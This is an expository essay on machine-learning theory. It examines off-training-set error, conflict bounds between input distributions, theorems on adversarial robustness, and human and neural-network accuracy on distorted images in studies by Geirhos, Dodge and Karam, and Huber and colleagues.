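Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, criticised how the learning theorem measures error. Off-training-set error leaves out the training inputs, so the test changes whenever the training set does. With three images, an algorithm trained on the first is tested on the second and third, while one trained on the second is tested on the first and third. Baxter compared this to an adversary who sees the training set before choosing the test inputs.

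Baxter then considers a test distribution that is fixed in advance. The theorem assumes that no training image ever appears in the test, so any image that could be in the training set must have no chance of being in the test, and the two distributions can't share any images. Baxter's example is a network that trains on handwritten characters and then has to recognise faces. Nobody would expect to prove much about such a case, and Baxter considers it of little interest because researchers normally try to draw training and test data from the same distribution.

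Testing a network on unseen distortions is close to the case that Baxter dismissed. Suppose a network trains only on clear colour photographs and is tested on noisy ones. The noise changes so many pixels that a noisy photograph will practically never be identical to a clear one. Geirhos and colleagues chose such tests to find out how well a system performs when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

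Baxter's way around the theorem, letting the two distributions overlap, therefore can't be used for unseen distortions. Label inheritance can still be used, because it relates the labels of clear and noisy photographs without requiring any image to appear in both sets. Baxter remarks that people always assume some relationship between training and test data, since otherwise training would be pointless, and label inheritance is one such relationship.

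Overlap would be worth little in any case. Suppose that labels are free and that a fraction r of the test images were also in the training set. An algorithm that memorises its examples gets all of those right and is at chance level on the rest:

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/k

With 16 labels and one test image in a thousand repeated, this is 6.34% instead of 6.25%.

Baxter also considered input spaces so large that training and test images almost never coincide, even when they come from the same distribution. He argued that the theorem doesn't apply there because it requires overlap to be impossible, not just rare. He is right about what the theorem assumes, but this difference barely affects accuracy. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) prove that off-training-set error differs from ordinary error by at most the probability that a new input is already in the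 training set. Since overlap is rare here, if free labels keep the error on unseen images at chance level, ordinary error must be close to chance level too. Wolpert also denies that a very large input space avoids the theorem.

Roos and colleagues bound that probability using the number of repeated inputs in the training data. For a standard data set of 5,000 waveforms with no repeats, they find with 95% confidence that the two kinds of error differ by at most 3.5 percentage points. For 20,000 records of letters, of which 1,332 are repeats, the limit is 65 points, which is too high to be very informative. They use their result to defend learning theory, since it turns a guarantee about ordinary error into a slightly weaker one about unseen inputs. They therefore call some conclusions people draw from the no-free-lunch theorems overly pessimistic. But they assume that training and test cases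 come from one distribution, so their guarantee doesn't cover a network trained on clear photographs and tested on noisy ones.

### When a distorted dog stops being a dog

Whether a label is still correct after an image is distorted depends on the label as well as the distortion. A dog is still a dog in a grey photograph, but removing the color can remove the difference between a ripe tomato and an unripe one. Turning an image upside down changes a 6 into a 9, though it doesn't change what we would call a truck. Geirhos and colleagues used both distortions, and their 16 categories are everyday objects whose labels stay correct under them.

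The strength of the distortion matters too. The salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel black or white with a set probability, which is 95% at the highest setting. In a picture with 50,000 pixels, only about 2,500 then keep their original values. The lowest contrast setting is 1%, which changes a pixel value v to 0.01v + 0.495. The dog's fur goes from 0.8 to 0.503, and the wall behind it goes from 0.2 to 0.497. If a computer stores the picture with the usual 256 levels of grey, the fur and the wall end up one level apart. A machine that reads exact pixel values can still detect the outline, but a person may see only a grey rectangle.

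Blur can remove an object altogether. If a photograph labelled "knife" shows a knife lying on a chair, a strong enough blur could make the knife disappear and leave a recognisable chair, which is another of the 16 categories. If the blurred image keeps its original label, "chair" counts as an error, even though it is a reasonable answer for someone who has to name what the picture shows. In Liu's terms, the blur has become a relevant perturbation because it has changed the true class. Low accuracy at such blur levels may partly reflect labels that no longer describe the image.

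If the contrast fell to zero, every photograph would become the same uniform grey. The dog and truck photographs would then be identical inputs, but they would keep their original labels. A classifier gives each input a single label, so it would mislabel at least one of them.

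## When must accuracy under one distribution cost accuracy under another?

The forced mistake at zero contrast lowers accuracy without creating a trade-off between distributions, because the classifier's accuracy on clear photographs is the same whichever answer it gives for the grey image. A trade-off arises only if the best answer for the same image differs between distributions, or if the classifier is too simple to give the best answers under all of them.

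### One rule that is best under every distribution

Write P(y | x) for the probability that y is the correct label of image x, and suppose that this probability is the same under every input distribution. A murky picture that shows a dog 80% of the time, for example, does so whether it turns up among blurred photographs or noisy ones. Under an input distribution D,

accuracy of h = the sum over all images x of D(x) × P(h(x) | x)

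Each term is largest when h(x) is the most probable label of x. Let h* be the classifier that always picks that label. The distribution D determines how much each image counts but not which label is most probable, so h* has the highest possible accuracy under every D.

For example, suppose three images show a dog with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and otherwise a truck. Then h* answers "dog", "dog" and "truck", and is right with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.6. If the three images make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the inputs, h* has an accuracy of 94%. If they make up 10%, 10% and 80%, its accuracy is 66%. No other classifier does better in either case.

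Accuracy drops from 94% to 66% because information is lost. The third image is ambiguous, and it is common in the setting with 66% accuracy and rare in the other. Blur and noise can also make images ambiguous, which lowers the best achievable accuracy. At zero contrast, even the best classifier performs at chance if the categories are equally frequent. Low accuracy under a distortion is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, in which any improvement under that distortion would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

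One classifier can be the most accurate under two distributions even if their label probabilities differ, as long as each image has the same most probable label under both. If an image is a dog 90% of the time under one distribution and 60% under another, "dog" is the best answer under both. If an image can occur under only one distribution, the classifier's answer for it doesn't affect accuracy under the others. For example, a moderately noisy photograph has random jumps between neighbouring pixels, while a blurred one is smooth, so almost no image could be both.

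### The conflict bound

Now suppose that some images have one correct label under D₁ and a different one under D₂. Let P₁(x) and P₂(x) be the probabilities of image x under the two distributions. Any answer to such an image is wrong under at least one of them. It adds P₁(x) to the error rate under D₁, or P₂(x) to the error rate under D₂, or both, and so it adds at least the smaller of the two numbers to their total. Summing over these images gives

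error under D₁ + error under D₂ ≥ the sum of min(P₁(x), P₂(x)) over all images x whose labels differ

A classifier reaches this minimum if it gives each disputed image the label from the distribution where that image is more probable, and gives every other image its correct label.

An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and vice versa. Suppose D₁ consists of upright digits, and D₂ of upside-down digits that keep their original labels. In D₁, 10% of the digits are labeled 6 and 10% are labeled 9. D₂ comes from a different collection, in which 4% are labeled 6 and 16% are labeled 9. If the other eight digits can be classified correctly in both orientations, only the shapes "6" and "9" have different labels under D₁ and D₂.

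| Shape on the page | Upright digits | Upside-down digits | Smaller probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "6", 0.10 | "9", 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 9 | "9", 0.10 | "6", 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two error rates therefore add up to at least 14%. A classifier that treats every digit as upright has an error of 0% under D₁ and 20% under D₂. One that labels both shapes "9" reaches the minimum, with errors of 10% under D₁ and 4% under D₂. More training data or a larger network can't reduce the total any further.

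Conflicts can also arise when categories differ in frequency between distributions. Suppose fog turns one dog in ten and one truck in ten into the same grey blob. The blob is probably a dog at a kennel where 90% of the pictures show dogs and the rest show trucks, and probably a truck on a motorway where the proportions are reversed. A separate classifier for each place could keep the error from blobs to 1%, but a single classifier that always gives the blob the same label has an error of 1% in one place and 9% in the other. This source of conflict disappears if the categories are equally frequent under every distortion, as they were in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

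### Classifiers that are too simple

Accuracy under one distribution can trade off against accuracy under another even when each input has the same correct label under both. Suppose a classifier measures only the amount of fine texture in an image, and labels the image "dog" above some threshold and "truck" below it. Clear trucks score 2 and clear dogs score 5. Noise adds 6 to every score, so noisy trucks score 8 and noisy dogs score 11. No single threshold classifies both the clear and the noisy images correctly, because noisy trucks score higher than clear dogs.

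With a threshold of 3.5, the classifier labels every clear photograph correctly but labels every noisy truck a dog. If dogs and trucks are equally frequent, its error on noisy photographs is 50%. With a threshold of 9.5, it labels every noisy photograph correctly but misclassifies half of the clear ones. The conflict bound is zero here because no score belongs to both a dog and a truck, and a classifier with three thresholds would label every photograph correctly.

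A more flexible classifier can remove a trade-off caused by limited flexibility, but not one caused by conflicting labels. The specialist networks of Geirhos and colleagues lost accuracy on distortions they had not been trained on, and that lack of training can explain the losses without either kind of trade-off.

### Perturbations that exclude each other

The clearest proof of an unavoidable trade-off in robustness concerns adversarial perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced. It has two equally frequent labels, +1 and −1, which we can call "dog" and "truck". Each input is a list of numbers, or features:

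1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p₀, and otherwise equals its opposite.
2. Each of d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The mean is η for a dog and −η for a truck.

Let d = 100, η = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.9. The sign of the strong feature gives the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 58%. But the sum of all 100 weak features averages 20 for dogs and −20 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

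Tramèr and Boneh consider two adversaries, both of whom know the correct label. The per-feature adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.4. For a dog, it subtracts 0.4 from each weak feature, which lowers the mean from 0.2 to −0.2 and makes the weak features look exactly like a truck's. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't reverse its sign.

The total-budget adversary can change the features by 2 in total, which is enough to turn the strong feature from 1 into −1. This is far too little to disguise the weak features, since shifting all 100 of them by 0.4 would require a budget of 40.

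| Rule | No perturbation | Weak features flipped | Strong feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Always "dog" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, the last two accuracies add up to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this is true of every classifier. A dog altered by the per-feature adversary and a truck altered by the total-budget adversary both have the strong feature of a dog and the weak features of a truck. The altered dogs and altered trucks have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

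This is a case of the conflict bound. Call an input type A if it has a dog's strong feature and a truck's weak features, and type B if it has a truck's strong feature and a dog's weak features. Each adversary produces the two types equally often, but type A inputs are all dogs under one adversary and all trucks under the other, and the reverse is true of type B. Each type has probability 1/2 under both adversaries, so the smaller of its two probabilities is also 1/2, and the classifier's error rates under the two adversaries add up to at least 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. This is true even if the classifier knows each input's type, and it can't do better without knowing it.

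The average of the two error rates is therefore at least one half, which is no better than random guessing. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs "mutually exclusive perturbations". They prove that per-feature changes and small rotations or shifts of an image are nearly mutually exclusive in a similar problem, where a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions and so hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

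The result depends on the size of the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh describe other budgets for which some nonlinear classifier withstands both the per-feature and the total-budget adversary, but a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, cannot. In that setting, the trade-off comes from the limits of linear classifiers and not from the problem itself.

### What networks lost when they trained on several attacks

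Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks to resist adversaries on real images, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They trained some networks on one type of attack and others on whichever attack did most harm to each image. Each type of attack had a limit on the change to each pixel, on the total change, or on the change's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

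| Images and type of limit | Accuracy after training on this attack alone | Accuracy after training on all the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| MNIST, total change | 78.5% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length | 71.8% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, total change | 66.2% | 62.5% |

A stricter measure, called union accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack on that image. The jointly trained networks had union accuracies of 52.4% on MNIST and 61.1% on CIFAR-10. Without any trade-off, these figures could have been as high as 71.8% and 66.2%. Still, joint training was far better than specialising. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on per-pixel attacks had a union accuracy of 16.4%.

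The MNIST losses result partly from the training method. The attacks used in training follow the gradient, which shows how the network's error changes as each pixel changes. The trained networks had gradients of zero in many places, so these attacks failed in training while attacks that didn't use gradients still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks lost accuracy on new images but got every attacked training image right. They were evidently flexible enough to fit those training images, and conflicting labels didn't prevent it.

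Tramèr and Boneh also found a case where the trade-off seems avoidable. Their rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 photographs left black pixels at the edges. A system could send images with these black pixels to a specialist in rotations and all others to a specialist in per-pixel changes. It would then match both specialists' average accuracy, because the two kinds of altered image hardly overlap. The jointly trained network didn't learn to do this.

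Later training methods have made modest progress. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 with a large network, and 29.1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. These figures aren't comparable with the 2019 results because the attacks were stronger. For example, they could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, instead of 4/255.

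*S2O* (2026) compares methods at equal budgets on CIFAR-10, using the same small type of network. With a limit of 2/255 per pixel, union accuracy was 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's method, 59.1% for Jiang and Singh's, and 59.9% for the paper's new method. With larger limits on both the per-pixel change and its Euclidean length, the figures were 35.6%, 37.1% and 37.5%, respectively.

The new method's union accuracy is almost the same as its accuracy against the most damaging single attack, which was 59.9% in the easier setting and 37.6% in the harder one. When the model classified an image correctly under that attack, it almost always did so under the others too. The remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from the difficulty of that one attack, although a model trained only against it might do better.

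### Dohmatob's "no free lunch" theorem

Some results about adversarial robustness are also called no-free-lunch theorems, but unlike Wolpert's theorem, they don't average over labellings. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) begins with a result that Tsipras and colleagues proved for the problem with strong and weak features. If the strong feature is right 70% of the time, a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has an accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against the per-feature adversary. A classifier that is right 99% of the time without an adversary is therefore right at most about 2.3% of the time with one.

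The figure 7/3 comes from the same reasoning as the conflict bound. The strong feature can point to a dog or a truck, and so can the weak features, which gives four combinations. In each one, the label that is correct with the adversary is wrong without it. Each combination has a probability of 0.35 in one setting and 0.15 in the other, so the accuracy gained against the adversary can be at most 0.35/0.15 = 7/3 times the ordinary error it causes.

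Dohmatob's own theorem covers a much wider range of problems. It requires the inputs in a class to be concentrated in a certain mathematical sense. The simplest example is a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. If a classifier has an error of e on that class, the critical distance is

critical distance = σ × √(2 ln(1/e))

For an adversary who can move each input by a distance ε greater than this,

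accuracy ≤ exp(−(ε − critical distance)² / (2σ²))

With an error of 1%, the critical distance is about 3σ. If an adversary can move inputs twice that far, or 6σ, accuracy is at most 1%. A 6σ move is small when there are many features. With 10,000 features, two random members of the class are typically about 141σ apart, and a 6σ move can change each feature by only 0.06σ.

The theorem relies on the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, most of the probability lies close to any region that isn't extremely improbable. The classifier gets only 1% of the class wrong, but at least half of the class lies within 2.3σ of those errors, so an adversary can cause a mistake on any input in that half by moving it at most 2.3σ.

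If a classifier makes no errors on a class, the formula gives an infinite critical distance, so the theorem sets no limit on perfect classifiers. It is also unclear how well real photographs meet the concentration condition. Dohmatob tested a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST and found that as the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly to chance level. The theorem predicts this pattern, but Dohmatob wrote that confirming it would take more extensive experiments. He also suggested that researchers may be giving the adversary too much freedom.

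### A bound on every image classifier, including people

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid any assumption about the distribution of photographs by counting all possible images. They consider every image of n by n pixels with a finite number of brightness levels, and call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of them all. For any classifier, any interesting class and any positive number c,

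share of the class that withstands every change to cn + 2 pixels < 2 × exp(−2c²)

If n is 224 and c is 2, fewer than 0.07% of the images in the class can withstand every possible change to 450 pixels, which is less than 1% of the 50,176 pixels in each image. Dai and Gifford show that a simple rule comes within a constant factor of this bound, so no general bound can be much stricter. The rule checks only whether an image's total brightness is above the midpoint.

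The bound also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person labelling images on a monitor, with a computer that stores each answer so that a repeated image gets the same label. Most possible images look like random static, and the person leaves them unlabelled. The labelled images then form an interesting class, so a small change can turn almost any of them into an unlabelled one. Dai and Gifford relate this to line drawings, where a few dark pixels can add a recognisable parachute to a photograph or to static.

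We can conclude little about photographs from this, because the bound gives every possible image equal weight. Photographs are such a tiny fraction of these images that all of them could be among the 0.07% that withstand the change. The bound also allows changes to what a picture shows, such as adding a parachute. This may change the correct label, in which case a good classifier should change its answer.

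### Distortions that ignore the label

Blur and noise, unlike an adversary's changes, don't depend on the label, and this makes a large difference even when the changes are the same size.

In the earlier problem with 100 weak features, the per-feature adversary subtracts 0.4 from each of a dog's weak features and adds 0.4 to each of a truck's. If random noise instead moves each weak feature up or down by 0.4, their sum still averages 20 for dogs and −20 for trucks, and its standard deviation rises only from 10 to 10.8. The sum then has the right sign 96.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% against the adversary.

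The total-budget adversary also has a random counterpart, which picks one of the 101 features at random and moves it by 2 in a random direction. The sign of the sum is then right 97.5% of the time, so this one rule is over 96% accurate under both kinds of random change, although no rule can be robust to both adversaries with the same budgets.

The same is true in Dohmatob's setting. Suppose a flat boundary separates the 1% of inputs that a classifier gets wrong from the rest. With 10,000 features, random noise of total length about 6σ typically moves an input only about 0.06σ towards or away from the boundary, so the error rises from 1% to about 1.01%. An adversary who can move inputs by about 6σ in any direction reduces the classifier's accuracy to at most 1%. Similarly, Dai and Gifford's bound guarantees that some change to 450 pixels will alter the answer, but not that a random change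 will.

The distortions that Geirhos and colleagues used were much larger than typical adversarial perturbations. Noise between −0.35 and 0.35 has a Euclidean length of about 45 on a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Jiang and Singh limited the Euclidean length to 2 for ImageNet. Adversarial theorems therefore don't show that large distortions are harmless, and strong noise can destroy the information a classifier needs.

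In practice, a classifier can also be robust to many distortions without being robust to adversaries. Jiang and Singh tested a network that other researchers had designed to withstand common corruptions such as blur and noise. It was 91.1% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, but its union accuracy against six unfamiliar types of attack was zero. Jiang and Singh's own network was 75.5% accurate on the corrupted photographs and had a union accuracy of 26.1%.

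Distortions that ignore the label can still conflict. Turning digits upside down, for example, makes 6s look like 9s and 9s look like 6s. Blur and noise would conflict only on images that are, for example, probably dogs if they are blurred but probably trucks if they are noisy. Such images should be rare at moderate strengths, since blurred and noisy photographs look so different. Extreme blur and extremely low contrast can both produce an almost uniform grey, but if all labels are about equally likely for that grey under both distortions, they lose information without creating a trade-off.

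### Liu's link between robustness and the theorem

Liu bases her reading of the no-free-lunch theorem on a formula. Let A₁ be a classifier's accuracy on the original inputs and A₂ its accuracy on the perturbed ones. Let A* be the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the same answer before and after the perturbation. Then

A₂ = A₁(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*)

If A* is less than one half, 2A* − 1 is negative, so higher accuracy on the original inputs means lower accuracy on the perturbed ones. If there are two labels and every answer changes, A₂ = 1 − A₁. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the original inputs then has 10% on the perturbed ones.

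With two labels, the formula holds if right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. Liu's theorem assumes only that the labels and the classifier's answers are evenly balanced, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and a perturbation changes ten of its answers. The formula gives an accuracy of 82%, but the actual accuracy is 80% if all ten answers were right before and 100% if all ten were wrong. With more than two labels, a wrong answer can also change to another wrong answer.

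Even where the formula holds, the trade-off depends on how the classifier responds to the perturbation. If the perturbation never changes its answers, A* is 1 and A₂ equals A₁. Liu finds no trade-off when A* is greater than one half. Her formula describes classifiers that are very sensitive to a perturbation, but it doesn't show that an accurate classifier has to be sensitive. The formula compares two input distributions without averaging over labellings, so it doesn't follow from Wolpert's theorem either.

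Liu's example of incompatible noise fits the distinction between lost information and conflicting labels. The input is a single quantum bit. Depolarising noise mixes its state with a completely random one, which only removes information. Bit-flip noise reverses the bit with a fixed probability. The two kinds of noise are incompatible only if that probability is greater than one half, because the bit is then more likely to be reversed than not, and the best answer is the opposite of the usual one. At lower probabilities, the usual answer is best under both kinds of noise.

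## How accurately do people recognise distorted images?

The human-accuracy claim is based on twelve experiments in which Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 answers. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and the one that compared colour with greyscale had three. All the participants were students, and one of them co-wrote the paper and took part in nine of the experiments.

Such small groups matter less here than they would in a survey, because each person gave at least 1,120 answers per experiment. In a typical experiment with eight severities, each person labelled 160 images at each severity, ten from each category. Five people therefore gave 800 answers at each severity, so an accuracy of 75% has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. That error applies only to those five people, and it is less clear how well a few students in their twenties represent everyone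 else.

### One glance at each image

The participants sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise for another 200. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Nobody saw the same image twice. Missed clicks, about 1.9% of trials, counted as errors.

The networks of the time passed an image through their layers once, in one direction, whereas the brain has many feedback connections that can revise a first impression. Showing the image briefly and then the patch of noise, called a mask, limits this feedback as far as an experiment can. The experiments therefore measured what people recognise at a glance, which is probably less than they could recognise with time to study a difficult picture. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans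 and neural networks*, observers traded speed against accuracy on images altered in colour, blur and noise.

People sometimes misidentify even clear photographs when they see them only briefly. They labelled 77.5% of cats correctly in undistorted colour photographs and called another 11.7% dogs. Some of the photographs show a small animal far in the background, which is hard to identify in a fifth of a second.

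### Accuracy by distortion and severity

Besides greyscale, reduced contrast, noise, blur and rotation, Geirhos and colleagues tested several less familiar changes:

- Opponent colours replace each colour with its opposite and keep the brightness the same.
- High-pass filtering removes broad areas of light and shade and leaves fine edges.
- Power equalisation gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail.
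- Phase noise treats the image as a sum of wave patterns and shifts each one by a random amount.
- Eidolons scramble the image locally, with a setting called "reach" for the strength. Three of the twelve experiments used them, each with a different degree of order in the scrambling.

The three networks compared, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, did about as well as people on greyscale and opponent colours. People were slightly more robust to low contrast, power equalisation and phase noise. They had a larger advantage on uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon.

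Six of the twelve experiments first appeared in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which gives many of the accuracies as numbers. The networks tested there were AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The noise width is the largest change to a pixel, and the images were grey and low in contrast even at a width of 0.

| Noise width | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
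|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.35 | 45.6% | chance level | chance level | chance level |
| 0.6 | 16.8% | chance level | chance level | chance level |

Two of the networks were at least as accurate as people without noise, but people lost much less accuracy when noise was added. Noise with a width of 0.1 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points and VGG-16's by about 46. At a width of 0.35, where the dog's fur and the wall behind it mostly overlap in brightness, people were still right seven times as often as random guessing. By then, the networks had largely stopped distinguishing between images. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of them and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%.

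On the most orderly kind of eidolon, the gap between people and the networks was largest at a reach of 8, where people averaged 75.3% accuracy and the networks 38.3%. Removing colour lowered people's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and the networks' by 4.8.

Low contrast was the only one of these distortions that a network handled about as well as people. People's accuracy fell from around 90% at full contrast to chance at 1% contrast, where VGG-16 was still right 17.5% of the time. At that contrast, a network can still use differences of one grey level that people may not see.

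How well people recognise objects also depends on the kind of noise. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* tested 20 observers with two kinds. One changed each pixel independently, and the other scrambled the phases of the image's wave patterns to produce cloudier noise. The observers recognised objects better in the pixel noise. In brain scans, activity in the visual cortex also distinguished the objects better in pixel noise.

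### Dog breeds with no time limit

A separate study, Dodge and Karam (2017), *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, let people look at each image for as long as they liked. Fifteen people recruited online had to tell apart ten breeds of dog, which is harder than telling a dog from a truck. They first browsed 25 example photographs of each breed and could look at them again while answering. Dodge and Karam discarded one person who got only 8% of the clear photographs right, slightly less than the 10% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on clear photographs was 92.9%, and the median time spent on each was six seconds.

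The test images had five levels of blur or five levels of noise. Dodge and Karam raised the maximum noise level after people still did well in preliminary tests. They compared people with three networks already trained on other images, VGG16, Inception and ResNet-50, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on blurred or noisy images. Fine-tuning made the networks more accurate, but they remained well below people on both distortions. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost accuracy faster under noise.

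The absolute accuracies in this study need some care because of how the test worked. Each image first appeared at its most distorted. If the answer was right, Dodge and Karam assumed that the person would also recognise every milder version, and didn't show them. If it was wrong, the next milder version appeared later. This prevents people from recognising a distorted picture they have already seen clearly, but it also gives credit for lucky guesses. Someone who guessed at random every time would score 10% at the strongest level and

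1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

at the mildest, because they would have had five chances by then. The networks took the test in the same way, so the comparison is fairer than the individual scores. People may still have had a small advantage, since anyone who noticed that images came back only after a wrong answer could rule out that answer the second time.

Geirhos and colleagues got a different result a year later, when networks they trained on a single distortion beat people on it. Differences in the test conditions could explain this. Dodge and Karam gave their participants unlimited time, and their networks had only 250 training photographs of the ten breeds. Geirhos and colleagues gave their participants, students in Tübingen, a fifth of a second and compared them with networks trained from scratch on a much larger collection.

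### Where people fail

Several of the twelve experiments increased the distortion until almost nothing was left to recognise. Strong high-pass filtering turns every photograph nearly uniform grey, and phase noise at its maximum of 180 degrees randomises the position of every wave pattern. People's accuracy was near chance on the strongest eidolons and at 1% contrast, and it was 16.8% at a noise width of 0.6. The footnote's claim of "high accuracies across distortions" is therefore true only over a range of severities. For noise, people keep at least three quarters of their original accuracy up to a width somewhere between 0.1 and 0.35.

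People fail in cases like these partly because the distortion has removed information. A failure would be more informative if the information were still there and people couldn't use it. Crowder and Malik (2022) provide a possible example in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*. They cut up and rearranged photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them for viewing, and offered five possible answers for each, so chance level was 20%.

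| Change to the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Four blocks rearranged | 100% |
| 64 blocks rearranged | 80% |
| Each pixel moved with probability 0.5 | 100% |
| All pixels moved | 37.5% |
| All pixels moved within four blocks, and the blocks rearranged | 30% |
| Colours separated and pixels laid out in a line | 0% |

Moving every pixel at random leaves little except the colours, so an accuracy of 37.5% is unsurprising. By contrast, the last change, which Crowder and Malik call "colour flatten", splits the image into red, green and blue channels and writes out the rows of each channel one after another. This follows a fixed rule and loses no information, so a program could restore the original exactly. Networks trained on flattened images correctly classified 44% to 47% of a large test set with 100 possible categories, while people recognised none of the few images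 they were shown.

The study is far too small to settle much. Crowder and Malik were the only two participants, and each change had about five images, so most of the human percentages come from about ten answers each. Random guessing would get all ten wrong about 11% of the time, so even the 0% could come from guessing. They also reused the same few images under different changes, so they may have remembered some of them. Crowder and Malik conclude that human vision is "largely unaffected" by extreme changes, but this is hard to reconcile with the bottom half of their table. The results fit better with people being robust to changes that leave large pieces of an object recognisable, but much less robust to changes that destroy its shape.

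People can also make mistakes on images where very little has changed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made adversarial images to fool many vision models at once, and adapted the models to match the early stages of human vision. The images that transferred well between models also influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. This effect is much weaker than the near-total failures that adversaries can cause in networks, but people may have weaknesses that nobody has found. Researchers can search for a network's worst case by following its gradients, and Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues point out that a comparable search is hardly possible in people.

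### What had the participants seen before?

Everyone has seen fog, dim rooms and things out of focus. If people do well only after such practice, their accuracy on blur resembles that of a network trained on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a person at their first carnival can still recognise objects through a shower of confetti.

The best evidence in this study that people can handle unseen distortions comes from eidolons. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues call extensive previous exposure to them "exceedingly unlikely", yet people were about twice as accurate as the networks at a reach of 8. But eidolons may be more familiar than they look, because their inventors designed them to resemble how objects appear at the edge of vision, where everyone has a lifetime of experience. Opponent colours and equalised power spectra are harder to connect with ordinary life, although they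 also impaired the networks' recognition less.

The participants also gained experience during the study. Before each experiment they practised for about ten minutes, with a beep and the right answer after every mistake. In the main part they received only their average score after each block of trials. Someone who completed all three eidolon experiments gave 3,840 answers, most of them on distorted images, so even without individual corrections, eidolons were no longer new to them by the end. Accuracy on the first distorted images would better measure how people handle an unseen distortion.

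### Children

Testing children is another way to separate ability from experience, because they have had less time to see distorted images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, collected 23,474 answers from 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Separate groups of children took part in three experiments, which covered salt-and-pepper noise, eidolons, and shape and texture. The first experiment provided human data on salt-and-pepper noise that Geirhos and colleagues had lacked. They had assumed from informal comparisons that people would handle it about as well as uniform noise.

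Huber and colleagues turned the test into a game for children. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the children pointed to one of 16 icons without a time limit. They practised on clear images and saw only one distorted example before the test, so prior training on the distortion is less likely to explain their results than those of the adults. However, the images were easier, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies.

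The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures. Much of the difference came from particular categories. The children recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults on aeroplanes. Huber and colleagues also calculated what share of its undistorted accuracy each group kept when the images were distorted. The youngest children kept about the same share as adults on noise and only a slightly smaller share on eidolons.

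Dividing in this way can make a weak observer look robust. Someone who guesses at random is equally accurate on clear and distorted images, and so has perfect relative robustness. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report absolute accuracy, which rises with age, most sharply between the youngest group and the 7- to 9-year-olds. On the two stronger levels of each distortion, the 13- to 15-year-olds averaged about 65%. The evidence that robustness is fully developed by about age five is therefore less direct than the evidence that young children already have a good deal of it. The youngest group was also small, with 15 children in the noise experiment and 11 in the eidolon experiment, according to the study's 2022 preprint.

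To estimate how much these children had seen, Huber and colleagues counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. A five-year-old has made about 254 million fixations in about 99 million seconds awake. Because consecutive views are usually similar, they counted one new image per 24 fixations for the low estimate and one per three for the high estimate, which gives 10.6 to 84.8 million images. The same method gives 84 to 675 million images for adults aged about 28, roughly eight times as many, but the adults' relative robustness was little higher. Two networks that had processed about 95 and 115 million images in training were 15% to 30% less robust than the youngest children.

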